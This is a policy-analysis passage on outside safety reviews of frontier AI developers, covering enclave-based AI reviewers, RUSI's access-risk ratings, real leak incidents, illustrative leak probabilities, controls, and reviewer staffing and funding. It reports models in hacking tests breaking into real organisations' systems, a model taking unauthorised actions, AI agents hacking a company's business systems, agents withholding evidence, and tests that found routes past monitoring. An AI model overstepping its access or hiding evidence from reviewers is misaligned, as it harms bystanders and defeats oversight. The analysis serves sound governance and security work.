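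If the candidate models had different weaknesses, choosing one at random after the developer has sealed its documents would make it harder for the developer to rehearse. Erasure also prevents anyone from later reading the model's reasoning to find its mistake. Keeping an encrypted copy for appeals would solve this, but the secrets would then remain after the review.

The developer might also use its own AI agent to decide what to reveal, as the inventor does. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) gave ten models the role of an inventor's agent and scored how much they revealed, from 0 to 1. None of the models was actually in an enclave. Their scores averaged 0.45 when they were told they were in one, 0.47 when an attestation check also passed, and 0.09 when it failed. Three of the ten revealed less after a successful check. A developer's agent might therefore withhold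 evidence for no good reason, so a safety review should specify in advance which documents the developer must load.

Even then, an AI reviewer can judge only what the documents contain, and Anthropic's unlogged agents left no records for it to review. A "no" from the reviewer also deserves less trust than a "yes", because a developer would rehearse to get a "no". A "yes" would be a good reason to send a human reviewer to look for the unmonitored route, but a "no" should not end the search.

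## How access for outsiders adds ways to leak or steal

Unlike an AI reviewer in an enclave, a human evaluator remembers what she has read, and her accounts, laptop and employer's servers may also hold some of it. She and each of these add to the developer's attack surface, which is all the people, accounts, devices and systems through which someone could leak or steal a secret. How much they add depends on what material she can access and where she keeps it.

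### The RUSI taskforce's risk ratings

In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published a taskforce's framework for rating these risks. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and people from frontier developers, in three online workshops in late 2025 and individually. Google, whose models evaluators test, supported the project, though the paper does not necessarily represent its views. An earlier matrix, in IST's *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, compared risks with degrees of access to AI models in general, while RUSI's covers only outside evaluators of closed models.

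The framework has seven categories of risk:

- **Model theft:** an attacker gets a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights or by training another model on its answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** an attacker learns enough about how the developer trained the model to build a similar one.
- **Model manipulation:** an attacker alters the model itself, for example by adding a hidden trigger.
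- **Safety bypass:** an attacker gets past the safeguards with carefully written inputs, leaving the model unchanged.
- **Accidental exposure:** someone reveals a secret by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** an attacker steals a reviewer's password or other login.
- **Access persistence:** an account stays open after the review ends, and someone misuses it.

Hurel and colleagues rate a risk as high if the access is a main means of attack, without which the attack would be significantly harder. They rate it as medium if the access helps meaningfully, and low if it helps only a little or indirectly. The table shows four of the eight kinds of access they rated, and a dash means they gave no rating.

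| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals | Test data and results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | – | Medium |
| Model manipulation | – | – | High | Low |
| Safety bypass | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
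| Access persistence | Medium | – | High | – |

Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access overall, because an attacker could use it to alter how the model behaves for everyone. This seems to conflict with Charnock and colleagues' view that Level 2 access, which lets an evaluator train the model further, is unlikely to pose significant security risks. The conflict mostly disappears if the evaluator trains a separate copy on the developer's servers and the developer deletes it afterwards, because damage to that copy wouldn't affect any customer.

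Test data and results are rated among the least risky kinds of access, along with ordinary queries, but high for accidental exposure. Evaluators work with them every day in transcripts, spreadsheets and drafts, so they have many chances to send a file to the wrong person. An attacker could learn from a leaked result which tricks a safeguard fails to stop.

The ratings describe how much each kind of access contributes to an incident, not how much damage the incident would do. Reading a model's internals and holding its test results are both rated high for accidental exposure. But leaked weights would usually do far more damage, because a developer can repair a weak safeguard exposed by a leaked result but cannot recall a copy of its model.

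Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and open to change. Some of the threats are theoretical, and companies disclose few incidents that could confirm them. Some entries are also debatable. For example, the paper gives no rating for access persistence when a reviewer can read a model's internals, although a thief could do great damage with a forgotten account that still had this access. Developers can use the table as a checklist, but they still have to judge their own systems.

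### Which incidents involved reviewers

The paper illustrates each risk with real incidents, but these did not necessarily involve evaluators. A leak through a company's sales software, for example, is a poor reason to keep out a safety reviewer.

In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, then leaked on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The recipients were doing research rather than auditing Meta's safety claims, but a reviewer with her own copy of the weights would create the same danger. If Meta had kept the weights on its own servers and let the researchers use the model through an interface, they would have had no file to post.

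A case from April 2026 came closer to a leak by an evaluator. Anthropic had limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

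Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg on how the group gained access. The contractor's employee had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software. The group had learned the format Anthropic used for other models' online locations from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, and used it to guess Mythos's location.

The group supported its story with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. CBS News reported that Anthropic had found no breach beyond those systems. The evidence that outsiders reached the model is therefore strong, but the account of how they did it comes mainly from one anonymous source. It is also unclear whether the employee was testing the model's safety or doing more routine work, such as rating its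 answers.

An outside evaluator was involved in three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, although no secrets leaked from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests that used an environment run by Irregular, an evaluation company. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access, and they broke into the real systems of three organisations. In the worst incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

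Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. RUSI's seven categories do not fit these cases well, because the victims were bystanders rather than the developer. Anyone who tests a powerful model without its usual safeguards needs to protect other people from the model, and the model from thieves.

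Reviewers had no part in two other incidents that might seem to count against them. In one, a contractor working on data for Anthropic left a folder open to anyone. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use when training Anthropic's models. Hurel and colleagues date the incident to July 2024, but the Business Insider article they cite appeared in July 2025. They use it as an example of access persistence, but it looks more like accidental exposure, since the contractor had set up the folder wrongly. Business Insider found no sign that anyone had misused the contents.

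A startup called Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's business systems in October 2026. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that Cathedral's AI agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic used. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

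*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that the intruders did not reach model weights, the code of Anthropic's AI systems, or customers' conversations with its models. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding security flaws, but Anthropic accused it of breaking the rules and exaggerating the danger. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, thought the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

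Cathedral's intrusion matters for how reviewers communicate. The messages it reached included discussions of advanced AI models, and Anthropic and METR had used a shared Slack channel to discuss unredacted risk reports. Nothing suggests that Cathedral saw that channel. Still, a developer that guards a risk report carefully should avoid discussing its most dangerous passages in an ordinary chat program, just as a bank regulator should have kept sensitive material out of its email.

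### How much six reviewers add

Employees can steal secrets too. In 2025, American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the computing systems the company uses to train AI. The useful question is therefore how much reviewers add to this existing risk.

Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. This number is invented for illustration. If *n* people know the secret, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

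1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*

Suppose also that a copy on a second organisation's systems has a 2% chance of being stolen each year, which is another invented number.

| Who or what holds the secret | 500 insiders | 20 insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders only | 39.4% | 2.0% |
| Insiders and six reviewers | 39.7% | 2.6% |
| Insiders and a copy elsewhere | 40.6% | 3.9% |
| Insiders, six reviewers and a copy elsewhere | 40.9% | 4.5% |

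The six reviewers add less than half a percentage point to the risk if 500 people already know the secret. If only 20 people know it, the reviewers add 0.6 points, which raises the risk by about 30%. A developer should count the people who know the particular secret, rather than all its employees. Hundreds of employees might know its test methods, while only 20 know about an unfixed fault in a filter.

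In both columns, the copy adds more risk than the reviewers do. At these rates, it is as risky as telling about 20 more people. Reviewers who work on the developer's own machines avoid creating this copy, which is a good reason to prefer a reading room or an on-site evaluator for the most sensitive evidence. If a review does need a copy elsewhere, the security of the second organisation's systems deserves at least as much attention as the backgrounds of the six people.

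When thousands of people already have access to a model, a few outside reviewers add very little to the chance of a leak. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, said thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access to the model and that a leak "was bound to happen". If each person had a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, an invented rate, the chance of a leak among 3,000 people would be about 95% a year, and adding six reviewers would barely change it.

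### Why the risks are not independent

The calculation assumes that leaks are independent, but they often share a cause. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic eventually found four incidents in which Claude had reached the internet during tests, all in environments built by the same partner. Counting these as four independent failures would exaggerate how many things had gone wrong.

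An extra copy can add less risk when the same flaw would expose both copies. If the developer and the evaluator each have an independent 2% chance of a break-in, the chance of at least one break-in is almost 4%. If instead every break-in would come through a flaw in software they both use, the chance stays at 2%, because an attacker who could reach the evaluator's copy could also reach the original. But the evaluator's other clients would be worse off, since one flaw could expose the secrets of every developer she works with.

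One leak can also make another more likely. The forum's users needed both the contractor's access and the details from Mercor to find Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor leak to an earlier breach at LiteLLM, a software supplier. If a similar breach raised each reviewer's yearly chance of leaking from 0.1% to 1%, adding six reviewers to 20 insiders would raise the total yearly chance of a leak from 2.0% to 7.7%. A developer should reassess its reviewers' accounts after a breach at any shared supplier, even if the stolen information looks harmless.

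Reviewers can also reduce the risk by finding weaknesses, as METR's researcher did in Anthropic's monitoring. Suppose 20 insiders know a secret and the developer's systems have a 5% yearly chance of a break-in, so that the total risk from leaks and break-ins is 6.9%. If six reviewers find faults, and fixing them cuts the chance of a break-in to 4%, the total falls to 6.5%, even counting the reviewers as possible leakers. Nobody has measured how often reviews have this effect, but a developer that counts only the added risk will overestimate the danger.

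### Which controls address which risks

Hurel and colleagues match most of the risks they identify with technical, procedural and contractual controls. The table compares five of these controls with the incidents above.

| Control | Main risk it addresses | How it applies to a real case |
|---|---|---|
| Work areas from which nobody can export files | Model theft | Researchers could not have posted LLaMA's weights |
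| Accounts and permissions that expire automatically | Access persistence | An expiry date might have closed the contractor's folder |
| Logging and review of sessions | Model theft | Someone might have noticed the forum's use of Mythos sooner |
| Hardware security keys | Credential compromise | A key stops a thief with a stolen password, but not an employee who misuses his own account |
| A duty to report breaches promptly | Accidental exposure and credential compromise | A supplier's warning lets the developer change logins and locations before anyone uses them |

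The forum's users should not have been able to reach Mythos by guessing where it was. A safer system would check whether each account has permission to use that model and refuse any account without it. This follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give people only the access they need for their work. This check would limit the harm from a stolen account or a dishonest user.

The paper's table of controls has no row for model manipulation, even though this is one of the main dangers of letting reviewers change a model's internals. A developer could give evaluators a disposable copy of the model. It could also compare the fingerprint of the model it serves to customers before and after a review to detect unauthorised changes.

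A contract that requires notice of a breach within 24 hours helps only after someone has detected the breach. The earliest incidents in Irregular's test environments dated from April 2026, but neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew about them until Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July. Anthropic identified all three incidents by the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. It says that checking every internet connection before the tests and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped.

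Some controls can also make a review worse. A developer that logs everything an evaluator does can see what she suspects. A third party could instead hold the detailed logs and open them only if there is evidence of a leak, while an automatic alarm flags unusually large transfers. Access expiry dates can cut off an evaluator just as she finds something, so her agreement should include a quick way to request an extension.

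Hurel and colleagues recommend a strict ban on data logging that someone could use to train a rival model. But an evaluator needs to keep enough transcripts to defend her findings if the developer disputes them. Her contract could let her keep those transcripts in secure storage for a fixed period and forbid her from training a model on them.

These measures cannot remove the risk, and each has weak points, as attacks on enclave hardware show. METR's rules on codenames and restricted outputs reduce the number of people who could leak a secret, but still depend on those people's honesty. The aim should be to make the remaining risk small compared with the value of what reviewers might find.

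### When security is an excuse

A developer could cite any of these risks as a reason to refuse a review it does not want. Hurel and colleagues themselves reject blanket restrictions on outside access, and quote a warning by the researchers Edward Kembery, Ben Bucknall and Morgan Simpson that overly strict policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research".

Such a refusal is hard to challenge without an agreed standard for what reviewers should get. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that the EU's AI Act did not specify minimum conditions for outside scrutiny, and that British and American proposals did not require any outside access. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* (2026) noted that access still depended largely on private companies and that there was no shared working definition of access, risk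 or suitable safeguards. The European Commission can now order access for its own evaluations, but an independent evaluator without the Commission's backing still has to ask the developer.

Debates about security also tend to lump together different groups of outsiders. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes between governments, independent evaluators, and the security researchers who use AI models to defend computer systems. A good reason to limit how many companies can use a powerful hacking model may not justify keeping its test results from an evaluator.

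Restrictions don't always keep out the people who pose the most risk. A Discord group got access to Anthropic's Mythos before CISA, the American cyber defence agency, did (Tech Brew, *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, 2026). After a later American export order, some early testers, including Cisco and Dragos, kept their access while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost it (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). The order, rather than Anthropic's policy, seems to have caused this. Who gets access to a model can depend on law, business and nationality as well as security.

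Suppose an evaluator asks two developers for a year of internal monitoring logs. The first replies that some entries reveal a fault in a filter, which its engineers expect to fix by 1 March. It offers her a sample without those entries, on a machine in its office, and the rest after the fix. The second replies only that sharing logs would create "security risks".

The first developer has named a threat that someone else could assess, offered a safer way to see most of the evidence, and set a date when its objection will end. The second may have an equally good reason, but has given her no way to tell. She could ask which of RUSI's seven risks it is worried about, and whether it would still object if she read the logs on its premises, without a phone or a network connection. That arrangement should remove most of its concern about a stolen copy, so if it still refuses, it may be more worried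 about what she would find.

She can also compare how the developer treats reviewers with how it treats other outsiders. Anthropic chose to give a very large number of its data vendors' workers some access, though it did not mean to switch off the biological-weapons filters for them. A developer in that position would struggle to argue that letting six supervised evaluators send test requests is too dangerous. It could more reasonably object to showing the evaluators a list of unfixed faults, which the vendors' workers never saw.

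Refusing a review also carries security risks. A test through a vendor's account could have exposed those missing filters. A developer that turns down such a test keeps one more person away from its systems but may leave a fault that thousands of others could exploit.

Some refusals will remain hard to judge, because the same log can both embarrass the developer and help an attacker. The developer could then explain its reason in confidence to someone who has already seen the evidence, as Anthropic did when it let METR check its reasons for redactions. The evaluator should also publish each refusal, as Transluce plans to do at OpenAI, with the general reason the developer gave. If a developer often cites security to withhold evidence that its competitors routinely show to reviewers, readers will have good reason to doubt the explanation.

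## How few reviewers there are and what a review costs

Even a developer that welcomes an outside review has to find people who can do it. METR had 35 employees in the summer of 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which summarises a report by Business Insider. METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000 and still had trouble hiring. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money to grow many times over but could not find the people.

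METR's finances support her point. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a page on a charity-data site, puts METR's operating budget for 2025 at about $8.2 million. In November 2025, METR said each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. METR's *Updates* reported in August that it had since raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, almost five times that total.

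AVERI, the auditing think tank, is smaller. In January 2026, Brundage named six colleagues in *The Launch of AVERI* and said that AVERI did not aim to become an auditor, beyond some pilot projects.

There seems to be no public count of people qualified to review a frontier developer. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the skills, as saying that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved.

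### Skills and conflicts of interest

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit the roles it lacks (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

A team of six can't meet that standard at a company with dozens of specialisms. To check a claim about monitoring, it might need a security engineer to trace how staff access the model, a statistician to design the sampling, and someone who has trained large models. None of them could judge whether a biology test was realistic. A small team therefore has to choose a narrow question or borrow specialists.

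People usually learn how frontier models are trained by working for a company that trains them, so strict conflict-of-interest rules exclude some of the best candidates. Barnes worked at OpenAI until 2022. Miles Brundage, who co-founded AVERI, spent seven years there and left in October 2024. Tom Cunningham, METR's senior economist, joined METR from OpenAI in late 2025. A ban on all former employees would keep all three from reviewing OpenAI, but a two-year ban would now exclude only Cunningham.

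Former employees often keep their shares, but Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate. A reviewer can sell shares in a listed company once any lock-up period ends, but shares in a private company may be hard to sell. Contracts can also disqualify whole organisations, including consultancies that sell a developer's products to their clients. Nobody seems to have measured how many qualified people these rules exclude.

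### What real reviews used

The public record gives the team size and duration of only a few reviews.

| Review | Reviewers | Duration | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring, March 2026 | 1 | 3 weeks | 0.06 |
| METR and Redwood Research's test of OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | 2 | 3 weeks | 0.12 |
| Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI (planned) | 6 | 4 months | 2 |
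| Britain's Huawei inspection centre, 2019 | 39 | 1 year | 39 |

Both monitoring tests found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, so a small team can do useful work if it only has to find a way past one system. It would need much longer to show that no other way exists. The Huawei inspectors had far more staff, but in their first decade they could not confirm that most of the equipment ran the code they had inspected.

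Developers don't publish the value of the computing that reviewers use. METR uses AI companies' models without paying, and AVERI says five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered it free credits. Free access may let an evaluator run more tests than it would if it had to pay, but a company could withdraw that access after a harsh report.

There is no public figure for the developer's staff time either. For one of METR's reviews, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. If each answer took an engineer two hours and a lawyer one, 24 answers would take 72 hours, or about two working weeks. A large company can easily spare that time, unless the same few engineers have to answer every question while also trying to fix the faults.

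### An estimate of the cost

AVERI's fundraising target offers a rough price for a reviewer's time. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that AVERI wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations. That works out as

$13 million / (14 × 2) ≈ $464,000 per person-year

Apollo plans to have six people work at OpenAI for four months, which adds up to two person-years. At AVERI's rate, that work would cost about $0.93 million, not including computing and security.

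This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. AVERI is a think tank whose staff do research and policy work, and the $13 million was a target rather than what it spent. METR's 2025 budget works out to only about $273,000 for each of its roughly 30 staff, and at that rate the same review would cost $0.55 million. But if all six reviewers earned METR's top salary, and overheads added 30%, the review would cost about $1.3 million. Time spent negotiating access and arguing over redactions would add to the cost.

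Security could add a lot to the cost of a review for a small organisation. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Reviewers can avoid some of the expense of security by using the developer's machines. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has supplied METR's team with equipment and workspace.

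The next table applies the $0.93 million estimate to two reviews a year of each developer. Four developers took part in METR's 2026 pilot, six companies signed the White House accord, and the EU safety code's drafters expected it to cover at most 15.

| Developers | Reviews a year | Person-years | Cost a year | Reviewers needed to review every developer at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 16 | $7.4 million | 24 |
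| 6 | 12 | 24 | $11.1 million | 36 |
| 15 | 30 | 60 | $27.9 million | 90 |

The cost of these reviews looks manageable, but staffing them is much harder. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest at least $2 billion over five years, or $400 million a year, which would pay for about 430 such reviews annually. METR lists 25 technical staff, so reviewing four developers at once would take nearly all of them, and six METR employees are already at Anthropic.

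New laws could raise demand for reviewers further. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires audits of whether developers keep their own promises. According to Irwin, a bill before the Massachusetts legislature would require annual compliance audits and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. If each evaluation took six people four months, evaluating four developers would occupy 24 people year-round.

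### How security rules shrink the pool

Each rule that protects a developer's secrets or a reviewer's independence removes some candidates. The next table starts with 200 qualified people who do not currently work for a developer. All the percentages are invented, and each applies to the people remaining at that step.

| Requirement | Share excluded | People left |
|---|---|---|
| No shares in the developer and no recent job there | 30% | 140 |
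| No current contract with it | 20% | 112 |
| Able to work on site for four months | 25% | 84 |
| Approved by the developer | 10% | 76 |
| Not in a cool-off period after reviewing a rival | 40% | 45 |

Forty-five people could fill seven teams of six, but only if they had the right mix of skills. If ten of the original 200 understood how to audit reinforcement learning, probably only two or three of them would remain. A developer that rejected one of them for a minor reason could greatly weaken a review of its training.

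The cool-off period has the largest effect on how many reviewers are needed, and its exact wording matters. Suppose four developers each have two four-month reviews a year, evenly spaced. Sixteen people could do all eight reviews if they moved straight from one to the next. If each person had to wait 12 months after every review, the same work would need 64 people. Letting reviewers return to the same developer without waiting would reduce that number, but they would then spend years with one company.

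That would worsen a problem with working on site. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a desk at the company and join its staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating reviewers would help, but it requires more of them, and each new one has to learn the company's systems and secrets.

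Requiring security clearances would shrink the pool of reviewers further by excluding most foreign nationals and anyone who can't wait months for vetting. Developers should therefore apply the strictest rules only to the evidence that needs them, so that someone who can't leave home for four months could still check a statistical method remotely.

### Who should pay

Developers can pay the most and start the soonest, as Anthropic's deal with Accenture shows. But an evaluator with one large client has a reason to keep that client happy, even if its fee doesn't depend on the findings. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

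Donations have let METR refuse developers' money while paying salaries that it describes as competitive with those at top AI labs. Barnes says METR needs people who might otherwise work at those labs, because the labs' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. But donors can lose interest, and a new organisation may struggle to attract them. At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million, enough to fund its planned 14 staff for about 14 months.

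Donors can also have conflicts of interest. AVERI accepts money from current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers, who may own shares that would lose value after a damning audit. Brundage told Kahn that these people "know where the bodies are buried" and would like more accountability. No donor provides most of AVERI's funding.

Governments have no commercial reason to protect a developer, and they already support some of this work. METR's funders include Britain's AI Security Institute, and the EU's AI Office pays METR for technical assistance. However, Irwin reports that most people working on independent auditing in the US expect politics to interfere with funding and staffing a government programme. American states have smaller budgets than the federal government. An evaluator that relied on a government contract might be slow to criticise that government's oversight.

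Under a levy, every large developer would pay into a fund, and an independent body would choose the evaluators. If four developers were each reviewed twice a year, the estimate above comes to about $1.9 million per developer per year. That is less than 0.4% of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million, the level at which California's law treats a frontier developer as large. A steady income would let evaluators hire permanent staff, and no developer could drop an evaluator whose report it disliked.

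A levy seems the best way to fund routine reviews, though it would probably need a law, and developers would lobby over the rate and who sits on the body. New York's levy pays for its regulator rather than outside reviews. Donations would still be useful for investigations that neither industry nor government wanted.

Voluntary pooled funding has been small so far. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, with grants totaling just over $5 million. The average grant would pay for about one person-year at AVERI's rate. Apollo Research received a grant to build tools that detect scheming, rather than to review a developer.

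### Ways to enlarge the pool

Brundage proposes an AI version of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the Enron scandal to oversee financial auditors. The new body could pay better than the government does, fine bad auditors and withdraw their accreditation. Accreditation would help newcomers win developers' trust, but it wouldn't train any reviewers, and a demanding test would shrink the pool at first. The test would also need a detailed standard to judge reviewers against, and Brundage calls the AI Evaluator Forum's existing standard, AEF-1, only an early "bronze standard".

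He also suggests combining people from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, safety non-profits and universities in one team. The Huawei case offers some evidence for this, since the Ernst & Young auditors found weaknesses in the inspectors' independence without examining the code. In an AI review, accountants could reconcile a developer's computing bills with its list of monitored systems. This would free the few people who understand how models are trained for work only they can do.

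Training new reviewers is slower, and Irwin warns that it may take longer than many people realise. Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are drafting a bill under which the government would do some of the auditing while independent organisations build up their staff. Reviewers can also come from outside the developers, and METR says its recent recruits include researchers from top PhD programmes. Each access agreement could reserve a place for a trainee, who would learn the work beside experienced reviewers. Developers might object to one more person knowing their secrets, but without trainees the same few people will have to do every review.

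AI could save the most labour on tasks with checkable answers, such as re-running a developer's tests or searching transcripts for a known kind of misconduct. If such tasks made up half of a review and AI did 80% of them, the labour would fall from two person-years to 1.2, and the cost would fall to about $0.56 million.

The other half depends on judgement, where AI has been much less useful. When Kinniment and colleagues at METR asked models to design new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI assistance would therefore reduce the need for people who can read transcripts more than the need for people who know what to look for, who are already the smaller group.

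Reviewers would also have to choose whose AI to use. The developer's model might overlook its own misconduct. A rival's model would normally run on the rival's servers, where the developer's secrets should not go. An openly available model run on the developer's machines would avoid both problems, but it would probably be less capable than the models under review.
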